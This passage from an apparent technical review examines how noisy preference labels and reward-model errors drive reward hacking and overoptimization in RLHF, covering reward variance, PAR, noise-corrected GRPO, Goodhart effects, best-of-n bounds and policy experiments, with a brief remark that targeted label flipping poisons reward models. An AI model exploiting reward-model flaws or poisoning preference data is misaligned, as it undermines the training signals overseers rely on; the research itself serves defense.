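They also find that mistakes about responses scoring below the policy's current average are usually harmless, since training makes those responses less likely anyway. Some errors help. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is more likely than the best one at the start, the policy comes to favor it and training stalls. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 too, the policy learned to produce the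 best one without stalling.

This makes accuracy a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gain in true reward with the reward models' accuracy. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for a version of accuracy that ignores the errors they consider harmless. A robust loss that raises accuracy on held-out pairs may fix mistakes that would never have affected the policy. To reduce hacking, it has to fix mistakes among responses that score above the policy's average.

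### Too little spread makes learning slow

The overconfidence argument treats narrow margins as safe, but they have a cost. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places a policy's own responses to one prompt. They prove that the time it takes policy gradient training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of

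(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This applies to the true reward as well as the proxy reward. If all the likely responses score about the same, the gradient is close to zero. The proof shows that higher-order derivatives are also small, so training can't start slowly and then quickly speed up.

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give nearly the same score to all those the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training a policy against such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training it against one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a single good response a much higher score than the rest. For best-of-n, by contrast, they show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

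To test this, they used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five proxy reward models on its labels. The proxies differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own responses; the rest came from UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that kept its ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used each one to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The table shows five of the seven rewards.

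| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

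Training on the compressed true reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, even training on the uncompressed true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the proxies. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in true reward, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward functions, so the exact values mean little.

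The advantage of high variance was temporary. With longer training on a proxy, true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance for every policy, produced the largest gain in proxy reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. This fits the overconfidence argument, although the models also differed in other ways.

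None of these experiments used flipped labels, but the theorem suggests that if flips or label smoothing halved every margin, reward variance would fall to a quarter and the minimum training time would rise by a factor of about 1.6. A developer can reverse a uniform reduction by rescaling the rewards, but uneven shrinkage is harder to reverse. With 20% of labels flipped, true margins of 0.20 and 4.60 become 0.12 and 1.35. Rescaling the rewards to restore the smaller margin brings the larger one back only to 2.25, so a much better response is still under-rewarded.

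Rescaling also can't recover a signal lost in noise. Razin and colleagues warn that when reward variance is low, random error can dominate gradient estimates, and scaling up the rewards amplifies the error too. In preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards didn't change their results. They suggest that training reward models for larger margins might help, whereas the overconfidence argument implies that margins should be smaller. Larger margins would help where the model ranks the policy's likely responses correctly, but would speed up hacking where the ranking is wrong.

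### Bounding the reward

Developers can also limit the effect of overconfident scores without retraining the reward model. Preference As Reward (PAR), the method that Fu and colleagues propose, compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt and uses

σ(r − r_ref)

as the reward. This is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that people prefer the new response. The function is steepest when the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts, and levels off as the policy's lead grows.

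PAR keeps the order of the responses but compresses high scores. In the earlier example, R3M's margin of 3.31 is about three times the plain loss's 1.05. PAR converts these margins to rewards of 0.96 and 0.74. Measured from even odds (0.5), the rewards are 0.46 and 0.24, so R3M's is only about twice as large.

PAR changes the relative spacing of the rewards, which changing β can't do. In the three-response example at scale 4, with the ordinary response as the reference, PAR turns the scores of 0, 4 and 6 into 0.50, 0.98 and 1.00. The hacked response then has almost no advantage over the good one, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has a true reward of 0.61, compared with at most 0.16 at any β with the original scores. But PAR would also erase most of the difference in reward between a good response and an excellent one.

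Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts, comparing several ways of adjusting the reward. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the supervised fine-tuned model that training started from, with another language model as the judge.

| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% | 70.5% |
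| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR kept the policy near its peak for longer than ordinary PPO did, which is useful when a developer can't tell exactly when to stop training. But it didn't produce a better policy than PPO's best. In a two-epoch test, PAR remained stable while the minimum-maximum method did not.

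Normalizing rewards by a running mean and standard deviation didn't prevent the collapse, so the large scale of the raw scores doesn't fully explain it. The minimum-maximum method is also a linear rescaling at any given moment, but it squeezes rewards into the range from 0 to 1. With a fixed KL coefficient, this gives the KL penalty more weight relative to the reward, which probably explains much of the method's success. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced hacking.

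PAR depends on the reward model's calibration. In these experiments, implied preferences matched the judge's win rates at first, but stopped matching them when the implied preference for the policy's responses rose above about 0.8. If a robust loss widened the reward model's margins, the policy would reach that level after a smaller real improvement, so the threshold wouldn't carry over from one reward model to another.

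With GRPO, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking even without PAR, which made only a slight difference late in training. They think this is because GRPO has no value function to destabilize. The limit that GRPO places on each advantage may also have helped. However, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that a bounded extra reward can still dominate the GRPO update when the responses in a group hardly differ in anything else, because dividing by the standard deviation scales it back up.

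### Correcting noise inside GRPO

Another approach is to apply flip correction to the rewards during policy training. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, do this for tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. A noisy reward model accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. If the policy is right with probability p, its average noisy reward is

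ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)·p

so noise shrinks every difference in success rate by the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The corrected reward subtracts ρ⁺ from the noisy reward and divides by that factor, which makes it right on average.

In standard GRPO this has no effect, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another cancels out in the normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the divisor. One version uses Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the spread that the rewards would have without noise. (The formula they print estimates the variance, so they presumably meant its square root.)

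A small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO while 20% of wrong answers were accepted and 10% of right ones were rejected. It reached 75.7% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Correcting only the rewards gave about the same accuracy, 75.4%, as expected from the cancellation. Changing the divisor too raised it to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached without noise.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies the ordinary advantage by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), because El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of flip rates for all prompts and subtracting the group average removes the constant. By the argument about scale, this is equivalent to a smaller β and a larger step size. The table shows this multiplier next to the accuracy on GSM8K.

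| ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | Multiplier | Qwen3-0.6B, before and after correction | Llama-3.2-1B, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 1.25 | 71.1% → 71.8% | 60.1% → 70.6% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.4% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 71.0% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 2.0 | 65.9% → 70.6% | 53.0% → 68.5% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 3.3 | 62.2% → 68.3% | 50.2% → 54.7% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 10 | 48.4% → 56.3% | 35.0% → 38.5% |

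Without noise, the Qwen model reached 74.3% and the Llama model 65.7%. The corrected Llama model beat its noise-free baseline in three of the five tests. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Alternatively, the baseline's settings may have been too cautious, and the multiplier made up for that. Yet a multiplier of 1.25 seems too small to add ten points, so differences between training runs may also contribute. Running the uncorrected method with β and the step size adjusted by the same factor would show whether the correction does more than rescale.

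The method also improved results with real reward models, after El Mansouri and colleagues converted the models' scores into right-or-wrong verdicts and estimated the flip rates. With AceMath-7B-RM, which rejected 39% of right answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. On a coding task, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

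The correction treats each wrong verdict as an independent random error. But a trained reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so a policy that finds a wrong answer the reward model accepts can keep repeating it. As it does, the share of wrong answers that the reward model accepts rises above the rate estimated before training.

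## Overoptimization: how selection turns reward error into worse responses

The case for cleaning preference data is that wrong labels add error to the learned reward, and optimizing for high scores favors responses that the reward model overestimates. If robust training reduces those overestimates, the policy should gain less from exploiting them, and reward hacking should fall.

Robust training can reduce a reward model's average error without reducing its error on the high-scoring responses that best-of-n and PPO favor. Held-out pairs can't show whether the error on those responses fell, because the pairs contain ordinary responses instead.

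### Selection with independent errors

Suppose a response's score is its gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a variance of v, scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + v). The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-n with n = 100 raises the expected score by 2.51·√(1 + v).

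Only part of that increase is an increase in gold reward. Gao and colleagues show that in this model the expected gold gain is the score gain divided by 1 + v, because the gold reward accounts for 1/(1 + v) of the variance in scores. The gold gain is therefore 2.51/√(1 + v). The table gives this gain, in standard deviations of the gold reward, for several amounts of error.

| Error variance v | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of 4 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
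|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.03 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 0.92 | 2.24 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.46 | 1.12 | 1.72 |

Under these assumptions, cleaning helps. Reducing v from 1 to 0.25 raises the gold gain at n = 100 from 1.77 to 2.24 and reduces the score's overstatement of that gain from 1.77 to 0.56. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

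Even at v = 4, drawing more samples always improves the result. Independent normal error reduces the gain from optimization but never reverses it, so some other kind of error must cause overoptimization.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes as optimization continues. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gold reward compared with that policy's average. Their results fit two formulas:

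- for best-of-n, R = d·(a − b·d);
- for PPO, R = d·(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a describes the initial improvement and b the later decline. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

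PPO moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. The methods look more alike at equal proxy reward, and PPO reaches a higher peak gold reward. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early and didn't improve gold reward at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

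They attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

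Every training label in this experiment was correct, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled the winner, but gold reward still fell. Removing every wrong label therefore can't prevent overoptimization by itself, although it may raise the peak gold reward or delay the decline.

Gao and colleagues also compared gold rewards at n = 1,000 and found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, which would support cleaning. But their reward models differed in size and amount of data, while a robust loss changes other things. It can alter the validation loss by changing only the margins, which has no effect on best-of-n.

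Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the decline more directly. If a developer divides PPO into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh data for each, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·log k. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

Gold reward can level off or fall if reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the error grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty then offers little protection. Some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, even though their responses are no better than the reference policy's.

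An example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. It can get the same increase from errors above a million in one response out of 100,000, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the 1% policy would have a KL divergence of 9.9, and getting the same increase from rarer, larger errors would require about as much divergence.

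Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that accepts only responses above some score. If the errors are independent of the gold reward and have a heavy enough tail compared with it, raising the threshold eventually returns the average gold reward to its level before selection. Bounding the reward, as PAR does, removes the enormous scores that PPO optimizes toward, but it can't help best-of-n.

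When errors are independent of the goal, heavy tails make strong optimization useless but don't leave the responses worse than at the start. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law, and calls the law strong when optimization does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example of the strong form, in which the goal's value can't be negative and the size of the heavy-tailed errors depends on it. As selection becomes stricter, the goal's average value falls to zero, the worst possible outcome.

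The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed little sign of heavy tails. When Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails.

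They suggest that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments came instead from dependence between error and quality. Such a decline can happen without heavy tails, even if the reward model doesn't overrate poor responses on average. In a case adapted from one of their examples, 90% of responses have gold rewards that are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores these responses exactly. The other 10% are poor responses with a gold reward of −2, which the reward model scores with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

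| Responses accepted | Share of all responses | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −0.20 |
| Score above 1 | 15% | 1.37 |
| Score above 2 | 2.3% | 1.94 |
| Score above 3 | 0.18% | 1.50 |
| Score above 4 | 0.016% | −0.91 |
| Score above 5 | 0.0024% | −1.92 |

Gold reward rises and then collapses because accurately scored responses so rarely get very high scores that stronger selection eventually picks mostly overrated poor ones. This reward model ranks 97% of random pairs correctly, excluding ties in gold reward, while a reward model in the earlier table that ranked only 65% correctly never made the result worse. Held-out accuracy therefore can't show whether optimization will eventually do harm, because that depends on where the errors are. To prevent the collapse here, robust training would have to reduce errors on the poor responses, which make up a tenth of the data.

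### What low average error guarantees

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much a low average error limits the damage from selection. They measure the reward model's error, ε, as the root mean square difference between its scores and the true rewards over the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the mean squared error on selected responses is at most n·ε², and the average error is at most √n·ε.

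If rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the average error on selected responses is at most 0.5 at n = 100. At n = 400 the limit is 1, which is no guarantee because errors can't exceed 1 anyway. The actual error can come close to this limit. A reward model that overrates one response in 400 by a full point and scores all the others correctly has an ε of 0.05, and a sample of 400 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated response.

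A small n has the opposite problem, because the sample may not contain a good response. Huang and colleagues describe this risk with a coverage number, C, which compares the reference policy with a better policy. C is the average, over the better policy's responses, of their probability under that policy divided by their probability under the reference policy. If the better policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

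C/n + √n·ε

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. Their sum is lowest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), where the sum is proportional to (C·ε²)^(1/3). If robust training halved ε, the best n would rise by 59% and the upper bound on the shortfall would fall by 37%. This benefit depends on the error over the reference policy's own responses, which held-out pairs written by other models don't measure.

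Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism. It subtracts a threshold from each response's score and selects responses with probability proportional to the result, ignoring those that score below the threshold. This limits how much selection can raise any response's probability to a fixed multiple, no matter how many responses the system draws. In tests on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall.

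According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), ordinary best-of-n is close to the best possible method for achieving a high win rate if the developer chooses n well. The paper's upper bound on the harm from reward hacking grows roughly as n times the share of pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly. For a reward model with 75% accuracy, the bound reaches 1 at n = 4, so it guarantees nothing for larger n. In the example with independent errors, a reward model with the same accuracy was still improving the results at n = 10,000. The bound covers the worst arrangement of errors, and real errors may do much less harm.

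Sriraman and Block also describe how to keep large samples from doing harm by choosing at random from a fixed top share of the responses. In the example of the 97% accurate reward model, choosing from the top 2.3% gives an average gold reward close to 1.94 for any large sample, but the developer still has to pick the share.

A related method, soft best-of-n, is more likely to choose higher-scoring responses but doesn't always choose the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The method reduced reward hacking only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

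### Chance errors on rare responses

Wrong labels do the most damage where there are few comparisons. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two effects of chance errors on responses that the data rarely cover. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response wins by luck and looks good, so the policy learns to produce it. In Type II, a decent response loses by luck and looks bad, so the policy learns to avoid it. (Type II isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the policy loses a good response and doesn't exploit a flaw.)

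These errors can occur even if nobody records a label incorrectly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 1 point lower than its competitor's still wins 27% of the time. If it appears in only one comparison and wins, the data contain no evidence against it.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and several related methods are vulnerable to both problems, using examples with three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, the best response is well covered, but one lucky win can lead the policy to favor a poor response. With probability at least 9.8%, the trained policy's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best available policy's. In the Type II example, training starts from the best available policy and lowers its reward by more than 0.1, with at least the same probability. Penalties for moving away from the starting policy don't prevent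 either result.

Robust losses and filters handle these errors poorly because they mostly identify a wrong label by its conflict with other labels, and a single label on a rare response may not conflict with any. Label smoothing at least limits the margin that such a label can produce, whereas flip correction keeps increasing it.

A method that penalizes rare responses avoids poor ones that look good, but it can also pass over good ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticizes InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative toward better responses that are slightly unusual. Its own method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. On GSM8K, this method's accuracy kept improving as n increased.

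Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, addresses both problems. One part favors policies that the data cover well, and the other adjusts the labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons gradually lose influence. Its largest leads over DPO were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following. POWER-DL trains the policy directly on comparisons, so these results don't show whether the same changes would improve a separate reward model.

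### How far to optimize with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat gold rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, and a share p of them is relevant to a given prompt. Since the data say nothing about any other response, a policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws. A separate argument limits what a policy can gain with a KL divergence of K. Together they give

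gold gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

For large budgets, the paper constructs a dataset and a proxy reward that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit. The attainable gain first grows as √K, like the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, and then levels off at a limit set by the data. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that data limit by only 37%. Dropping 20% of the 300,000 lowers it by less than 1%, so a filter loses little from having fewer comparisons, as long as it doesn't remove whole kinds of prompts.

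To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to get more data. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

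In a noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability implied by the gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. For the smallest model, √(log M) then explained 95.1% of the variation and log M explained 95.4%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, √(log M) explained 96.3% and log M explained 95.7%. The slow growth with data therefore persists under noise, but ten reward models per setting are too few to determine the exact formula.

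This noise is easier for a reward model to handle than uniform flips, because it fits the Bradley-Terry model. Aouad and colleagues used only the plain logistic loss, so they didn't test whether a robust loss would raise the peak.

The rule implies that the KL divergence at which to stop should grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theory leaves the right value very uncertain. The gain Aouad and colleagues prove is attainable stops growing at K = log(p√(2M)), while their upper limit on the gain keeps rising until K = log(1 + 2pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, these two values of K correspond to n of about 2,100 and 1.6 million. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, and a smaller p would reduce both values.

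It is also unclear whether the rule applies to PPO. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to the higher-scoring of the 8,192 responses they had already drawn, without training any policies. A policy trained with PPO can learn to write responses that the reference policy would almost never produce, and the reward model may be much less accurate on those.

Developers who can get trusted scores for a sample of responses have a more direct way to choose n. HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, ranks the responses by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If g(u) is the average gold reward at rank u, it looks for the n at which

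∫ g(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

The left side is the rate at which gold reward changes with n, so it is zero where gold reward peaks. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

Gold reward can rise, fall and rise again as n increases, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one peak or trough. Suppose gold reward is 0 for responses that the reward model ranks below the top 10%, 1 from there to the top 0.1%, 0 from there to the top one in a million, and 1 above that. Average gold reward is then 0.95 at n = 50, 0.01 at n = 10,000 and almost 1 at n = 10 million. Their claim holds if g, the gold reward at each rank, changes direction no more than once. A new loss or filter can change g, so developers need to find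 the stopping point again for each reward model.

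## Experiments with policies trained on noisy and robust reward models

Several groups have optimized policies against noisy and cleaned reward models to test whether robust training reduces reward hacking. Their policies have at most 8 billion parameters, and the papers from 2024 use language models that are now far out of date, so the direction of those older results matters more than their magnitude. Most of the tests let policies end up at different distances from their starting points, and only the best-of-n tests compare methods at equal KL divergence. None of the papers reports calibration measurements alongside its policy results, so readers can only infer the role of overconfidence from how each training method affects the margins.

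### What flipped labels cost a policy

CRM is the filter in which two reward models select data for each other. To motivate it, Zhang, Jing and colleagues ran a simulation with two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one trained without added label flips and one with 30% of the labels flipped. They used PPO to optimize a policy of the same size against each, and took the gold scores from a public 6.9-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model.

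Gold reward improved throughout training with the clean reward model but declined later in training with the noisy one, which also produced a policy with a larger KL divergence from the reference policy. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with the clean reward model won 74.3% of its comparisons, and the policy trained with the noisy one won 48.7%. The rates sum to more than 100%, so both policies must have been compared with the same model, apparently the supervised fine-tuned baseline that the paper uses elsewhere, with GPT-4 as the judge.

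The larger KL divergence is surprising. When each pair has many labels, a 30% flip rate shrinks every margin to 40% of its true size or less. For small shifts at a fixed β, the optimal policy's KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the margins, so the noisy reward model should have produced about a sixth of the divergence. Reward normalization could cancel the shrinkage, but that alone wouldn't move the policy further than clean labels did. The noisy model had probably memorized some labels or learned accidental patterns that carried large rewards, which PPO then exploited.

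Because the two policies stopped at different KL divergences, the gap in win rates reflects both worse ranking and stronger optimization. It also applies only to the end of training. The noisy policy's gold reward had been higher earlier, so stopping sooner would have reduced the harm from noise.

The harm also varies by task. Zhang, Jing and colleagues also used DPO to train policies with and without CRM's filter. GPT-4 compared each policy with the supervised fine-tuned baseline on 300 prompts per task. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

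| Task and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, DPO | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Helpfulness, DPO with CRM | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 71.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| Harmlessness, DPO with CRM | 78.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| Summaries, DPO | 68.5% | 56.0% | 46.5% |
| Summaries, DPO with CRM | 67.5% | 64.5% | 61.0% |

With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO dropped 22 points on summaries and 7.5 on helpfulness. CRM's filter recovered about two thirds of the drop on summaries and four fifths of the drop on helpfulness. On harmlessness, DPO did better with 40% of its labels flipped than with none, mainly because many of its losses became ties. Label noise is unlikely to have caused this improvement, so single training runs may differ by several points for other reasons.

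### Training on the easier half of the data

Zhang, Jing and colleagues also asked which comparisons in HH-RLHF help a policy, this time without flipping any labels. They recorded each pair's loss over several epochs of reward model training. They labeled the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss reliable, the half with the highest unreliable, and the half whose loss varied most ambiguous, so the ambiguous set overlaps with the other two. They trained a reward model on each set and one on all the data, then optimized a policy against each reward model with PPO.

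| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness, wins and losses | Harmlessness, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable half | 40.7% and 21.6% | 64.3% and 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0% and 25.0% | 40.3% and 20.7% |
| Unreliable half | 20.3% and 30.0% | 34.0% and 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% and 47.4% | 23.3% and 18.0% |

Training the reward model on only the reliable half of the data gave a better policy than training it on all of it. That policy led by 12 points on helpfulness and 27 on harmlessness, measured by wins minus losses. With 300 prompts per test, those leads are about two and four standard errors.

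The unreliable half can't consist mostly of reversed labels, because the policy trained with it still won more often than it lost on harmlessness. It probably mixes wrong labels with correct labels on difficult pairs. On helpfulness, the ambiguous pairs did the most damage. People also find many of these pairs hard to judge, so a reward model trained almost entirely on them learns from nearly random labels.

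These results are evidence against overconfidence being the main danger. A reward model trained only on low-loss pairs sees few labels that would limit its margins. If wide margins did more harm than wrong labels, the reward model trained on the reliable half should have produced a poor policy. But the paper doesn't report the margins or KL divergences for these four runs, and stronger optimization might have changed how the policies ranked.

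### PPO without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from PPO in their 2024 experiments, so that differences between reward models would show up more clearly in training. They compared five reward models trained on HH-RLHF:

- one with the plain logistic loss;
- one with added margins;
- one with suspect labels reversed;
- one with suspect labels reversed and added margins;
- one with suspect labels softened and added margins.

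With the plain and margin-only reward models, KL divergence rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely. The perplexity of the policy's text, which measures how unpredictable the wording is, also fluctuated. With the three denoised reward models, KL divergence rose steadily.

This experiment comes close to a direct test of the overconfidence argument because it varies labels and margins separately. With or without added margins, runs were unstable for both reward models trained on the recorded labels and stable for both trained on reversed labels. The instability therefore seems to come from wrong labels rather than wider margins.

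The test is lenient, though, because without a KL penalty the overall scale of the scores affects only the speed of training, so wide margins can do less harm than they would at a fixed β. The researchers don't report how far apart the five models' scores were, and they note that the score ranges differ too much for a direct comparison.

GPT-4-turbo then compared the finished policies on harmful prompts written by Anthropic's red team and on 100 helpfulness prompts. On the harmful prompts, the policies trained with the four modified reward models all clearly beat the policy trained with the plain one. They beat it by less on the helpfulness prompts. The policy trained with the margin-only model was also better than the plain one, despite its erratic KL divergence. Wang and colleagues suspect that labels on harmful prompts are especially noisy. Using the reliable half of HH-RLHF also improved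 harmlessness more than helpfulness, which supports that view.

### Exact rewards in robot simulations

In 2024, Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M, the loss that caps the influence of contradictory labels, on three simulated robots. The simulator computes the true reward exactly, whereas tests with language models depend on an imperfect judge. Their reward models had only two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained the policies with PPO and no reference policy, so the comparison doesn't involve KL divergence.

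They simulated three kinds of labeling error, each at three levels. In the first, the labeler errs more often when two clips are close in quality. In the second, the labeler gives too much weight to the end of a clip. In the third, someone reverses the labels of the clearest pairs. The table averages scores over the robots and levels. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

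| Kind of error | Plain logistic loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| More errors on close pairs | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Too much weight on recent events | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Clearest pairs reversed | 0.46 | 0.51 |

R3M had a higher average return than the plain loss in 26 of 27 settings. The exception was the HalfCheetah robot with 6.25% of the labels reversed, where R3M scored 0.90 and the plain loss scored 0.94. That difference is small compared with the variation between the ten training runs, as are most of the differences in R3M's favor. Only five of the 27 differences exceed two standard errors, so the consistency across settings is better evidence for R3M than any single result.

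R3M gained least under the third kind of error, even though that kind most resembles the few outliers its theory assumes. It gained most when errors fell mainly on close pairs. With enough data, such errors only shrink an ordinary reward model's margins, so R3M's advantage must come from limited data or from how its different margins affect PPO.

The average return depended more on which labels were wrong than on how many. An attacker can therefore do far more damage to a reward model by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping the same number at random. The lowest noise level, 6.25%, implies batches of 64 pairs, which puts the highest level at 25%. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, all on the clearest pairs, the average return fell to 0.13 with the plain loss and 0.21 with R3M, so the robust loss recovered little.

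Two features of the design make these numbers optimistic. The researchers collected new comparisons from the current policy at each stage, which limits overoptimization. They also tuned the settings to get the highest true return, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

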